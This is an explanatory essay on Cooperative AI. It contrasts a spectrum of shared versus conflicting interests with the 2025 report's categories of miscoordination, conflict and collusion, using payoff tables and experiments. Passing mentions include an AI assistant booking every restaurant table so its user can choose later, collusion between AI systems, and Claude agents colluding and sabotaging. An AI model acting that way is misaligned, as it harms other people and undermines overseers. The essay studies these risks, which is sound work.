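# The spectrum from common to conflicting interests in Cooperative AI research

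## Games with shared, mixed and opposed interests

Cooperative AI is the study of how people, organisations and AI systems can act together in ways that benefit them all. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out an agenda for the field and sorted cooperation problems along several dimensions, listing first how far the parties' interests agree or clash.

Interests in traffic can be shared, mixed or opposed. Two self-driving cars that meet on a road need to keep to the same side, but either side works equally well. A driver who wants to cross several busy lanes needs another driver to make room, and the other driver will do so only if the car moves on instead of staying in the lane. Two drivers who want the last parking space have opposed interests, at least over the space itself.

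Researchers commonly arrange games on a spectrum from fully shared to fully opposed interests, with mixed interests in between. The spectrum comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### How to read a payoff table

A "game" is any situation in which two or more parties each make a choice and the outcome depends on all of their choices. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives the example of two people who share a computer network. Each can run either software that slows down when the network is congested (the correct version) or software that never slows down (the defective version). If both run the correct version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the defective version, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one runs the defective version, that person has no delay and the other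 has a delay of 4 milliseconds.

| | Ben: correct | Ben: defective |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: correct** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **Anna: defective** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Anna and Ben are the *players*. A *strategy* is a player's way of choosing. In this game, a player can pick one of the two versions or choose between them at random, for example by tossing a coin. Each cell of the table is an *outcome*, and its numbers are the *payoffs*, which measure how good the outcome is for each player. Anna's payoff is listed first. The payoffs are negative because delay is bad for the players.

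A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. We can find one by holding one player's choice fixed and checking whether the other would gain by switching. Switching from the correct version to the defective one cuts Anna's delay from 1 millisecond to 0 if Ben runs the correct version, and from 4 to 3 if he runs the defective one. She does better with the defective version whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom-right cell, where both run the defective version and wait 3 milliseconds.

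Both players would prefer the top-left cell to this equilibrium, so it is not *Pareto-efficient*. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no player can become better off without another becoming worse off. The other three cells are all efficient, including the two in which one person waits 4 milliseconds and the other doesn't wait at all, so an efficient outcome can be unfair. The game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example of a situation in which sensible individual choices lead to a result that nobody wants.

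### Three classes of game

In a game of *pure common interest*, every outcome that is better for one player is better for all. The standard example is two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules.

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both driving on the left and both driving on the right are equilibria, and both are Pareto-efficient. In a third equilibrium, each driver picks a side by tossing a coin, which is worse for both because they end up on clashing sides half the time. Anna and Ben's interests don't conflict, but they can still crash because nothing in the table gives either of them a reason to expect the other to choose left rather than right.

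In a *mixed-motive* game, the players' interests agree over some outcomes and conflict over others. Suppose Anna and Ben are friends who want to spend the evening together but can't reach each other by phone. Anna prefers the café and Ben prefers the park, but each would rather meet at the other's preferred place than not meet. The following table uses the payoffs that Shoham and Leyton-Brown give for the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple chooses between two films.

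| | Ben: café | Ben: park |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: café** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna: park** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The friends agree that meeting at the café is better than not meeting, but they disagree about whether the café is better than the park. Both meetings are equilibria and both are efficient, so neither criterion selects between them. The friends can also miss each other, either because each goes to their own favourite place hoping the other will give way, or because each politely goes to the other's. The payoffs are the same in both cases.

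In a game of *pure conflicting interest*, every outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other. In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna takes both coins if the sides match, and Ben takes both if they differ.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Anna: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a *zero-sum* game. More generally, a *constant-sum* game is one in which the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because the loser always wants to switch. The equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with even odds, so that neither can gain by guessing the other's choice. Every cell is Pareto-efficient, since any gain for Anna is an equal loss for Ben. It is hard to say what failed cooperation would mean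 here, because no outcome is better for both players than any other.

### The same prize and the same team

Players have common interests when they rank the possible outcomes in the same order, which similar goals do not guarantee. Two firms bidding for one contract may both say "we want to win the contract", but "we" refers to a different firm each time. Their payoffs are 1 and 0 if the first firm wins, and 0 and 1 if the second wins. Two engineers on the same bid both get the contract or both go without, so their payoffs are 1 and 1 or 0 and 0. The distinction matters particularly for software, because identical programs with identical instructions can have opposed interests. If a seller installs copies of a trading program for two rival customers and instructs each copy to maximise its owner's profit, the copies' interests are opposed wherever one owner's profit is the other's loss.

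Common interest doesn't require equal rewards. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that partners may take fixed shares of a total, or shares that change as the total changes, provided that they rank all the outcomes identically. If one engineer always receives 70 per cent of a bonus and the other 30, both want the largest bonus. But if the split depends on whose design the firm submits, they could disagree over which design to submit.

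A person can also share interests with some players and have opposed interests to others in the same game. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz in which two teams of three played a zero-sum game against each other. The experimenters separated all six players and connected them by telephone on a single shared line. Players had to communicate plans to teammates, whose interests were identical to their own, while their opponents listened in, and the rules forbade codes arranged in advance.

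### Schelling's two extremes and Lewis's spectrum

The idea of the whole spectrum from common to conflicting interests also comes from Schelling's book. He thought game theory had produced good advice about pure conflict but little about wars, strikes, negotiations or raising children, where people have opposed aims but still depend on each other to avoid disaster. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on his 2005 award in economics, he turned attention away from games such as chess by insisting that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests.

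He proposed treating the zero-sum game as "a limiting case rather than a point of departure". At the other extreme he placed the game "in which the players win or lose together". To show that all three sorts of game belong to one family, he used the example of Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they get off at the same one, they are in pure conflict. If both win by choosing the same station, they have a pure problem of coordination. If both win by choosing the same station but each prefers a different one, they are in the position of the two friends above. The three versions differ only in their payoffs, and in all of them each man's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do, knowing that the other is reasoning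 about him.

Schelling observed that in pure conflict a player wants secrecy, and promises and threats have no effect because the opponent can protect himself by choosing at random. In pure coordination, a player wants to be as easy to read as possible. Games between these extremes call for some secrecy and some openness, and Schelling settled on the name "mixed-motive" for them. Applied to a player, the name refers to "the ambivalence of his relation to the other player", not to confusion about what he wants.

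Schelling also gave a geometrical test, in which each outcome is a point on a graph with one player's payoff along each axis. The points lie on an upward-sloping line in a game of pure common interest and on a downward-sloping line in a game of pure conflict. In a mixed game, the line between at least one pair of points slopes upwards and the line between at least one other pair slopes downwards. The friends' game is mixed because the slope is upwards from no meeting (0, 0) to the café (2, 1) and downwards from the park (1, 2) to the café. The network game is mixed too. Both users gain by moving from two defective versions to two correct ones, but they disagree about which of them should be the only one to run the defective version.

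This test sorts games into classes but does not show whether one mixed game is closer to conflict than another. The idea that mixed games differ in this way is explicit in *Convention* (1969), in which the philosopher David Lewis used Schelling's games to explain how a convention such as a language or a rule of the road can exist without anyone having agreed to it. Lewis wrote that Schelling's games "range over a spectrum", and that those between the ends are "mixtures in varying proportions" of conflict and coordination.

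Lewis needed the idea of proportions because his examples rarely involve purely common interests. People who want to meet usually care a little about where. He therefore limited himself to games in which common interest predominates. His rough numerical test, for which he set no cut-off, is that the gap between the players' payoffs within any one cell should be small compared with some of the gaps between cells. In his meeting-place example, the largest gap within a cell is 0.5 and the largest between cells is 1.5. In the friends' table above, the figures are 1 and 2, so the conflict is relatively larger.

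Even Lewis, though, did not count every game near the cooperative end as a coordination problem. He also required at least two outcomes in which each player would do strictly worse by switching alone, and no player would gain if another player alone switched. Without this, he argued, the players' task is usually trivial, because there is only one sensible outcome.

### Ranked and numerical payoffs

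A phrase like "varying proportions" makes sense only if the sizes of the payoffs are meaningful, and often they aren't. *Ranked* payoffs give only the order of the outcomes, from best to worst. The definitions of the three classes given above require only rankings, and Dafoe and colleagues used rankings to reduce all two-by-two games to a list of 144. *Numerical* payoffs also show how much better one outcome is than another.

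Game theorists usually derive such numbers from choices between gambles. They assign 1 to Anna's best outcome and 0 to her worst. For any outcome in between, they look for the gamble between the best and the worst that she would find exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. If that gamble gives her a 0.7 probability of the best outcome, the value of the outcome in between is 0.7. As Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this procedure works for anyone whose preferences meet a short list of consistency conditions.

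The resulting scale differs from money, since most people would take a sure payment of nearly a million dollars over an even chance of two million or nothing. It also has no natural zero or unit, so an analyst can multiply all of Anna's payoffs by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the preferences they represent. Tripling Ben's payoffs in matching pennies leaves the game the same, even though the payoffs in each cell no longer add up to a constant. Lewis therefore defined pure conflict as a game whose payoffs sum to zero after suitable rescaling. For the same reason, the theory does not imply that a payoff of 2 for Anna is worth as much as a payoff of 2 for Ben.

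Players who rank the outcomes of a game in exactly opposite order may still be able to gain by cooperating. Suppose a dispute has three possible endings: Anna wins everything (10, 0), Ben wins everything (0, 10), or they fight to a draw (2, 2). Their rankings are exactly opposed, so this is a game of pure conflicting interest. But if they can make a binding agreement to toss a coin for the whole prize, each expects 5 on average, and both prefer that to the draw. If the draw were worth 5 to each, they would gain nothing from the coin toss. Schelling noted in a footnote that once players can use chance, opposed rankings are not enough to rule out cooperation, and a game leaves no room for it only if the outcomes lie on a *straight* downward line. Every constant-sum game meets this stricter condition, but some games of pure conflicting interest, including this one, do not.

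Size matters at the cooperative end as well. Lewis gave a game in which two players always receive the same payoff.

| | Ben: A | Ben: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: A** | 3, 3 | −26, −26 |
| **Anna: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Anna and Ben would both like to meet at A. But if Anna chooses A and Ben doesn't, the payoff is −26, so she should choose it only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that he will too. If that payoff were −1 instead, the ranking of the four outcomes would stay the same and the players' interests would still coincide perfectly, but 40 per cent confidence would be enough. Lewis measured how hard an outcome is to reach by how confident the players need to be. On that measure the two versions differ greatly, though they occupy the same point at the common-interest end of the spectrum.

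Current teaching in the field uses the spectrum alongside distinct categories. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in an introductory course, begins with three categories: fully cooperative, fully competitive and mixed-motive. Students then place six cases on a scale from most cooperative to most competitive, including warehouse robots, people who fish from the same lake, and two friends who prefer different meeting places. Finally, they devise a finer classification of their own.

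Each exercise describes failed cooperation differently. A position on the line relates the failure to how far the parties' interests diverged. A category distinguishes failures among parties who want the same outcome from failures among parties who don't. A richer description would also include features such as the number of equilibria and how much a party loses by guessing wrong. Which description should researchers use when people or machines could have done better together but didn't?

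## The 2020 agenda's case for a spectrum

Dafoe and colleagues use four dimensions to describe situations in which parties may be able to achieve joint gains or avoid joint losses. The first is the degree of common versus conflicting interest, which they treat as a spectrum. Pure common interest is at one "edge" and pure conflicting interest is at the other. Mixed-motive games fill the "broad middle", where interests agree and clash "to varying extents". Cooperation is possible in principle everywhere except at the edge of pure conflicting interest.

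The other three dimensions are the kinds of parties involved, the researcher's perspective, and the scope of the field. The kinds of parties matter because what works among machines can fail among people. For example, self-driving cars that coped well with one another have struggled with human drivers who inch forward at a junction. A researcher can take the individual perspective and try to make one party, such as a self-driving car, better at cooperating, or take the planner perspective and look for rules that would benefit a whole population, such as the best congestion charge for a city.

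Unlike the others, scope concerns the research and not the situations that researchers study. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish Cooperative AI from AI alignment, the study of how to give a machine the preferences that its user intends. If alignment succeeds, the user and the machine have purely common interests, which puts them at one end of the spectrum. Cooperative AI takes preferences as given and deals mainly with several parties whose preferences all matter. Two people with perfectly aligned assistants can still want different things, and their assistants will then have conflicting goals.

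In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus had already argued that AI researchers should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest. By 2020, though, the best-known work on AI systems that interact with others dealt with purely conflicting interests.

### Why zero-sum games were attractive

The famous results were victories in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft. These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's win is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that researchers favoured them because they are "especially tractable". Matching pennies, in which Anna wins if two coins match and Ben wins if they differ, is a simple example that shows why they are tractable.

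Suppose Anna wants to be safe whatever Ben does. She can use the *maximin* rule, which means working out her worst average result for each way of playing and picking the way whose worst result is best. If she shows heads with probability p, she gets 2p − 1 on average when Ben shows heads and 1 − 2p when he shows tails. She wants the largest v such that both averages are at least v, which is v = 0 at p = 0.5. With any other p, one of the averages is negative, and Ben can choose it.

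Problems of this form are *linear programs*, in which the goal is to maximize a quantity subject to conditions that all plot as straight lines. Computers can solve very large ones efficiently. Von Neumann showed in 1928 that the maximin strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are also equilibrium strategies, as *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) recounts. A computer program that has found such a strategy is guaranteed a minimum average result against any opponent, so its designer doesn't need a theory of who the opponent is or how they think.

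It doesn't matter if the game has several equilibria either. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, explain that equilibria in these games are interchangeable. If Anna plays her part of one and Ben plays his part of another, the result is still an equilibrium.

Most of these advantages disappear for the two friends who want to meet but prefer different places. If Anna plays her part of the café equilibrium and Ben plays his part of the park equilibrium, they miss each other. Maximin is still easy to compute, but it does poorly here. Anna's safest strategy is to go to the park, which she likes less, two times in three, because this gives her an average of 2/3 wherever Ben goes. Likewise, Ben goes to the café two times in three. They meet on only four evenings in nine and average 2/3 each, when either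 could have had 1 by meeting at the other's favourite place. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding an equilibrium in every two-player game, and a player who finds one still can't be sure the other has chosen the same one.

Research on zero-sum games has still been useful for other games. Dafoe and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimisation, a learning method that came out of work on poker and that researchers later applied to mixed-motive games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven constructed games with room for mutual gain in which two players who both use maximin, a zero-sum method, do better than they would in any Nash equilibrium. Their examples still hold after small changes to the payoffs, as long as at least one player has three or more options.

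The agenda raises a different objection. Players in two-player zero-sum games have nothing to cooperate about, so a program can't learn to cooperate by playing them. Problems of trust, or of making a believable promise, arise only when interests partly agree. Dafoe and colleagues therefore wanted the new field to "point away from zero-sum games and towards social dilemmas", meaning situations like the network game, where each party gains by defecting but all lose if all defect. They saw this shift beginning in work on Hanabi, a card game that the players win or lose together, and in simulations of alliances and tax policy.

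### What the citation study shows

Dafoe and colleagues used citations to check whether the preference for conflict went beyond a few famous programs. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to label papers on multi-agent problems as dealing with common interest, mixed motives or conflicting interest, then examined how often papers in four fields cited each kind. In machine learning and in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, around 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interest, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

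The agenda calls its labels a "rough proxy", which seems right. A keyword can show that a paper mentions chess, but not that it studies conflict. A paper on how a person and a chess program can play well as a team might get the same label as a paper on how to beat a grandmaster, and a paper on zero-sum games that used none of the keywords would be missed. These errors matter less in a comparison between fields if they affect every field equally, but they may not. Economists who study pure conflict might write about contests or constant-sum games and rarely mention chess, in which case part of the gap would be a difference in vocabulary. The agenda does not report checking the labels by reading the papers.

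Citation counts also measure fame. If many of the citations in the 10–15% went to a few well-known Go and poker programs, the study would add little to the list of famous victories.

The study suggests that machine learning and reinforcement learning cited conflicting-interest work far more than neighbouring fields did. The share of their multi-agent citations that went to such work was at least two and a half times the share in other multi-agent research, and at least five times the share in economics. But even taken at face value, the numbers don't support the broader claim that the two fields have "focused heavily" on conflict, because at least 85% of their multi-agent citations went to papers that the keywords did not label as conflicting-interest work. The study also can't show which field had the right balance.

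### Counting two-by-two games

The agenda also argues that pure conflict is rare among possible games. Its example is the smallest interesting kind of game, in which two players have two options each, and it considers only how each player ranks the outcomes.

Anna has four outcomes to rank. If she is never indifferent between two of them, she can put any of the four first, any of the remaining three second, and so on, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings. Ben also has 24, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables. Each game appears in four of these tables, because swapping the rows (Anna's options) or the columns (Ben's) doesn't change the game, so there are 576 ÷ 4 = 144 distinct games.

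For each of Anna's 24 rankings, exactly one of Ben's is identical and one is the reverse. Each edge therefore has 24 tables, or 6 games after dividing by four. The remaining 132 games, about 92 per cent, are mixed.

This fits what Dafoe and colleagues wrote under their figure of the 144 games, that the "overwhelming majority" involve some common interest. The exact number is 138. They took the classification from Robinson and Goforth, who, as Marris and colleagues describe, laid the games out in a 12 × 12 grid like a periodic table, so that neighbouring games have similar properties. According to *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010), the arrangement reflects how far interests are aligned, as well as symmetry and the number of equilibria. Some authors count 78 games instead of 144 because they treat games that differ only in which player is which as the same game. This hardly changes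 the proportions: 3 games have identical rankings, 3 have reversed rankings and 72 are mixed.

The games in the middle also differ in how many equilibria they have. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning for language models, uses the 144 games as its problems. It notes that 18 have no equilibrium, 108 have one and 18 have two, counting only equilibria in which neither player randomises. The following table sorts the games by how far the players' interests agree.

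| | No equilibrium | One | Two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rankings | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Mixed | 16 | 100 | 16 | 132 |
| Reversed rankings | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| All games | 18 | 108 | 18 | 144 |

When rankings are identical, the outcome both players like best is always an equilibrium. A second equilibrium exists only if their second choice is in the diagonally opposite cell. When rankings are reversed and Anna's two favourite outcomes are diagonally opposite, there is no equilibrium, because one player always wants to switch, as in matching pennies. But most games in which somebody always wants to switch are mixed, and so are most games in which the players have to settle on one of two equilibria.

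Symmetric games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, look the same to both players and are always mixed if there are no ties. As in the network game, the players must agree on which is better of the two outcomes in which they choose alike, and disagree on which is better of the two in which they choose differently.

Leaving out ties is a serious restriction. The driving game, the friends' game and matching pennies all have ties, so none of them is among the 144. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) points out that only 78 of the 726 ranked two-by-two games are free of ties, again treating games as the same if they differ only in which player is which. Ties make both edges rarer still, however. If the players' positions do matter, the total including ties is 1,413. Allowing for ties gives each player 75 possible rankings, which come down to 21 once the labels of the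 options no longer count. So there are 21 games with identical rankings and 21 with reversed ones, or 1.5 per cent each. (One game is in both groups, because neither player cares what happens.)

### Rare among possible games and rare in life

The count is correct, but pure common interest is as rare as pure conflict. Of the 144 games, 138 contain some common interest, and the same number contain some conflict. If rarity were a reason to stop studying pure conflict, it would also be a reason to stop studying pure common interest. Yet Dafoe and colleagues expect research on pure common interest, along with research on mixed motives, to be "particularly fruitful".

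Few games fall at either edge because the definitions are strict. Two random rankings of four outcomes have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical and the same chance of being reversed. If each player has three options instead of two, there are nine outcomes and each chance falls to 1 in 362,880. The better reason for treating the edges differently is that players have something to cooperate about only at the common-interest edge, however many games are at each.

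Dafoe and colleagues give two further reasons to think pure conflict is fragile. With three players, at least two usually have something to gain by working together. And even two players with opposed rankings may find common interest if one can pay the other. Suppose a dispute can end with £10 for Anna and nothing for Ben, or with £3 for Anna and £2 for Ben. Anna prefers the first ending and Ben prefers the second. But if Anna wins the £10, pays Ben £3 and spends £1 on fees, they end up with £6 and £3, which is better for both than the second ending. No payment could make both better off if the two endings were worth the same in total.

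Pure common interest can be just as fragile, though, as the two engineers would find if either could change how they split their bonus.

A count of possible games also doesn't measure how often each one occurs. Drivers choose a side of the road every day, while some of the 144 games may never have come up outside a textbook.

Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is "relatively rare in the real world", but they offer no figures. The belief is plausible because opponents usually have something they both want to avoid. Even drivers competing for a parking space could benefit from a deal. In one of the agenda's examples, a driver waiting for a space blocks the cars behind him. He would happily let them pass if he could trust them not to take the space, and they would happily pass.

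Whether two parties are in pure conflict depends on how much of their situation one includes. Two firms bidding for a contract are in pure conflict if all that matters is which of them wins. If we include the cost of preparing the bids, both would prefer a process with less paperwork. Almost any conflict becomes mixed once the description is wide enough, so it is easy to defend the claim that pure conflict is rare. But the shared interest may be too small to affect what anyone does.

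The Cooperative AI Foundation goes further than the agenda and tells students that virtually all their interactions with other people could count as mixed-motive. Its practical reason for concentrating on these cases is that companies already have commercial incentives to make AI agents work well together when the agents' goals are fully shared. It responds to the suggestion that developers could simply build friendly and altruistic agents by saying that developers can make money from agents that are strategic and hard to exploit.

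### More conflict and less conflict

If nearly every real situation mixes common and conflicting interests, calling a situation mixed tells researchers very little about it. A spectrum is more useful because it lets them say that one mixed situation involves more conflict than another, and make predictions from that.

The clearest example in the agenda concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that commit nobody to anything and don't themselves change the sender's payoff. Dafoe and colleagues write that cheap talk generally works better as preferences become more aligned. With purely common interests, nobody has a reason to mislead. With purely conflicting interests, talking is pointless, because each side does better to ignore any message the other wants it to hear. Three classes (purely common, mixed and purely conflicting interests) would be enough to describe these two extremes, but not to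 express the claim that cheap talk generally works better as preferences become more aligned within the mixed class.

In another of the agenda's examples, an investor and an entrepreneur each know something about a possible business, but neither knows enough to go ahead alone. If they have enough common interest, they can tell each other what they know. If they don't, the investor can't rely on what the entrepreneur says and has to look for evidence that would be costly to fake. An entrepreneur who has put all her savings into the business has little reason to oversell it. One who draws a salary whether or not it succeeds has more reason, and one who has put in half her savings is presumably somewhere in between. A spectrum from common to conflicting interests is a natural way to describe these three entrepreneurs.

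Dafoe and colleagues go back to classes of games, rather than a spectrum, when they discuss how groups sustain cooperation. In common-interest games, shared expectations about what others will do, which they call conventions, can be enough. In mixed-motive games, groups can reinforce such patterns with rewards and punishments, creating what Dafoe and colleagues call norms. The distinction depends on whether anyone has a reason to break the pattern, which has a yes or no answer.

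The Cooperative AI Foundation asks its students to work in both ways, and its ranking exercise is a good test of how far intuition goes without a measure. Robots that move stock around a warehouse clearly belong near the cooperative end, and two friends who slightly disagree about where to meet are probably not far away. The other cases are harder to place. Buyers and sellers in a street market both gain from a sale, but every pound off the price is a pound less for the seller. People who fish from the same lake don't bargain with each other, but they may all go hungry if nobody limits their catch. Two groups of researchers looking for a cure for the same disease both want patients to recover, but each may also want to find the cure first. Students who think mainly about how directly one party's gain is another's loss will put the market closest to the competitive end, while those who think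 about how badly things could go wrong may choose the lake.

These students could agree about every fact and still disagree about the order, because they are ranking different things. The finer classification they devise later in the course allows for this. The suggested starting points include standard games from game theory and any cases that seem to fall between the classes. In an earlier exercise, they try to think of a situation that fits none of the three classes.

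The course also mentions that agents whose ultimate goals are almost fully aligned may still behave as if they had mixed motives, because each knows things the others don't. Two hospital departments might both want patients treated as quickly as possible, for instance, but each might exaggerate its need for staff because neither can check the other's figures. Such cases are awkward for any line based on what the parties want. The departments' goals put them near the cooperative end, but an observer who saw only their negotiations would put them much further along.

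## The 2025 report's case for separate kinds of failure

Suppose the two hospital departments exaggerate their needs and nurses end up on the wrong wards. The hospital could tell from the departments' position on the spectrum how far their interests diverge, but not what sort of failure it has to fix. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues what can go wrong when advanced AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with some independence, interact with each other. It divides failed cooperation into named kinds instead of placing it on a scale.

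### Three classes of game and two kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in two steps, first asking whether we want the agents to cooperate at all. We do if the agents manage a shared fishery, but not if they set prices for rival sellers. They put unwanted cooperation between AI systems in its own category, *collusion*.

Cases where we do want agents to cooperate fall into three classes of game, depending on whether the agents' objectives are exactly the same, different but overlapping, or completely opposed.

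| Agents' objectives | Class of game | Name for failed cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same | Common-interest | Miscoordination |
| Different but overlapping | Mixed-motive | Conflict |
| Completely opposed | Constant-sum | None |

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a clear objective but fail to coordinate their actions to achieve it. *Conflict* is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that isn't Pareto-efficient, whether or not any agent is hostile. The third class of game, in the last row, has no named failure because the agents have no joint gain to miss.

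Hammond (2023) used the same scheme in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave while the report was in progress, asking the same questions in the same order. He described the mixed-motive failures more loosely then, as "cooperation failures, conflicts, tragedies of the commons". In the 2025 report, the term for all of them is "conflict".

Unlike Dafoe and colleagues' spectrum, the 2025 scheme has no degrees within the mixed-motive class. Two friends who can't agree on a café and two states on the edge of war are in the same class, and if either pair does worse than it could have, the result has the same name.

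### What counts as falling short

The best argument for the split is that falling short means something different in each class. If two agents always receive the same payoff, the gap between the highest payoff they could reach and the one they got measures how badly they did. In Lewis's game with a possible payoff of −26, players who meet at B get 1 instead of 3, a shortfall of 2, while players who miss each other in the worst way fall short by 29. Both players would agree on these figures. Hammond and colleagues can therefore describe agents as miscoordinating "to the extent that they fall short of this optimum".

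The two friends' game has no such figure. If they miss each other, Anna loses 2 and Ben loses 1 compared with meeting at the café, but Anna loses 1 and Ben loses 2 compared with meeting at the park. Nothing in the game favours either comparison. The losses add up to 3 in both cases, but the sum has no clear meaning because the friends' payoffs are on separate scales. That leaves only a yes-or-no test of whether the friends reached one of the efficient outcomes.

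An engineer can train a fleet of warehouse robots to raise a single number. But an engineer building assistants that plan evenings for pairs of friends must first decide, on grounds other than engineering, how much weight to give each friend's evening.

Because efficient outcomes can be unfair, the word "conflict" applies in odd ways. In the network game, it applies when Anna and Ben both run the defective version and Anna waits 3 milliseconds, but not when only Ben runs it, even though Anna then waits 4.

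Differences in remedies also give the split some support. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces what it will do and the others follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In the network game an announcement achieves nothing, because each user does better with the defective version whatever the other has promised. But announcements also work in some mixed-motive games, such as the one between the two friends. Once Anna tells Ben that she is on her way to the café, his best choice is to join her, and they can disagree only about who gets to announce first.

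*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, separates these failures more sharply. It treats miscoordination as a "proper failure", in which agents don't reach their objectives, and recommends technical fixes such as communication standards and better error handling. On its account, conflict and collusion are expected from agents that maximise their own utility, and safety training won't reliably remove them. This describes the network game fairly well, since each user's choice there is individually sensible, but it fits the friends less well. If each politely goes to the other's favourite place, neither has gained anything from pursuing their own interests, and a phone call would have solved the problem.

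### What better capabilities would fix

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They don't expect the same for conflict or collusion, and they warn in a footnote that outcomes in those cases may get worse as capabilities improve.

An agent's extra skill helps all the agents when they have the same objectives, but when their objectives differ, it can use some of that skill to get more for itself. The report's most everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. People could always have done this, but few would spend hours calling restaurants. An assistant needs only minutes, and if everyone has one, restaurants fill up with bookings that nobody will use.

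Private information is another obstacle that skill may not remove. A seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would pay has to choose between a higher price and a better chance of a sale, and sometimes loses a deal that would have suited both by asking too much. The buyer has a reason to hide that amount, however skilled both of them are. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not solve such problems "by default".

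Hammond and colleagues hedge both halves of the prediction, and there is little direct evidence for the half about conflict. They also say AI could reduce conflict by searching through more possible settlements, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. They cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of AI agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. This shows that conflict was common among the models of 2024, but it does not show that conflict increases with ability.

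The report's argument about miscoordination can now be compared with evidence from stronger models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published 18 months after the report, describes coordination failures among groups of its Claude agents, along with collusion and sabotage. The agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with defined requests and responses, but they have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. So miscoordination has persisted despite rapid progress since the report. It may be less frequent than it was, but only running the same test on older and newer models could show that.

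### An ambulance and two conventions

Hammond and colleagues classify only one of the report's 13 case studies as miscoordination, an experiment they ran themselves. In it, two AI drivers share a two-lane road when an ambulance comes up from behind. The ambulance can pass if both pull over to the same side, but if they choose different sides, they block both lanes.

The drivers were copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022. The experimenters gave one copy extra training on US rules, under which drivers move right to make way, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples and people checked them. In each simulation a third model, GPT-4 Vision, described the road scene in words to both drivers. Each driver then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. The experimenters counted a failure whenever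 the two actions clashed and blocked the ambulance.

The US driver and the Indian driver failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 per cent). Two copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5 per cent).

The difference is far too large to be luck. The specialised pair did worse than two drivers who each pick a side by tossing a coin, who would clash only about half the time, probably because each specialised driver reliably followed a rule that worked at home. But the specialised drivers had both extra training and conflicting rules, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Testing a pair of US drivers, or a pair of Indian ones, would have shown how much of the failure came from the conflict, but Hammond and colleagues report only the mixed pair and the untrained pair.

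The experimenters call their experiment simple and warn that it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. It can show that agents which each behave sensibly among their own kind may fail together when nobody wants them to, but not how often this would happen on a road. It also provides little evidence about objectives, since neither driver received a payoff for letting the ambulance through. The shared objective is the experimenters' description of what the drivers ought to want.

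The result casts some doubt on the idea that better capabilities will solve miscoordination. All the drivers came from the same model, so the pair that failed was presumably about as capable as the pair that succeeded. The untrained pair probably did well because two copies of one model tend to make the same guess. A more capable driver might notice which way the other car is moving, or ask. But if it has to act at once, it can't work out by intelligence alone which of two equally good rules the other driver learned. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the remaining problems to arise where decisions must be made in a split second or communication is impractical.

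### How close is "approximately the same"?

The report's initial definition of miscoordination requires agents to have "identical" preferences over outcomes. Hammond and colleagues note that even players on one sports team rarely meet this condition, since each may care who scores the winning point as well as whether the team wins. They think AI agents will meet it more easily, because a developer can give several agents exactly the same goal.

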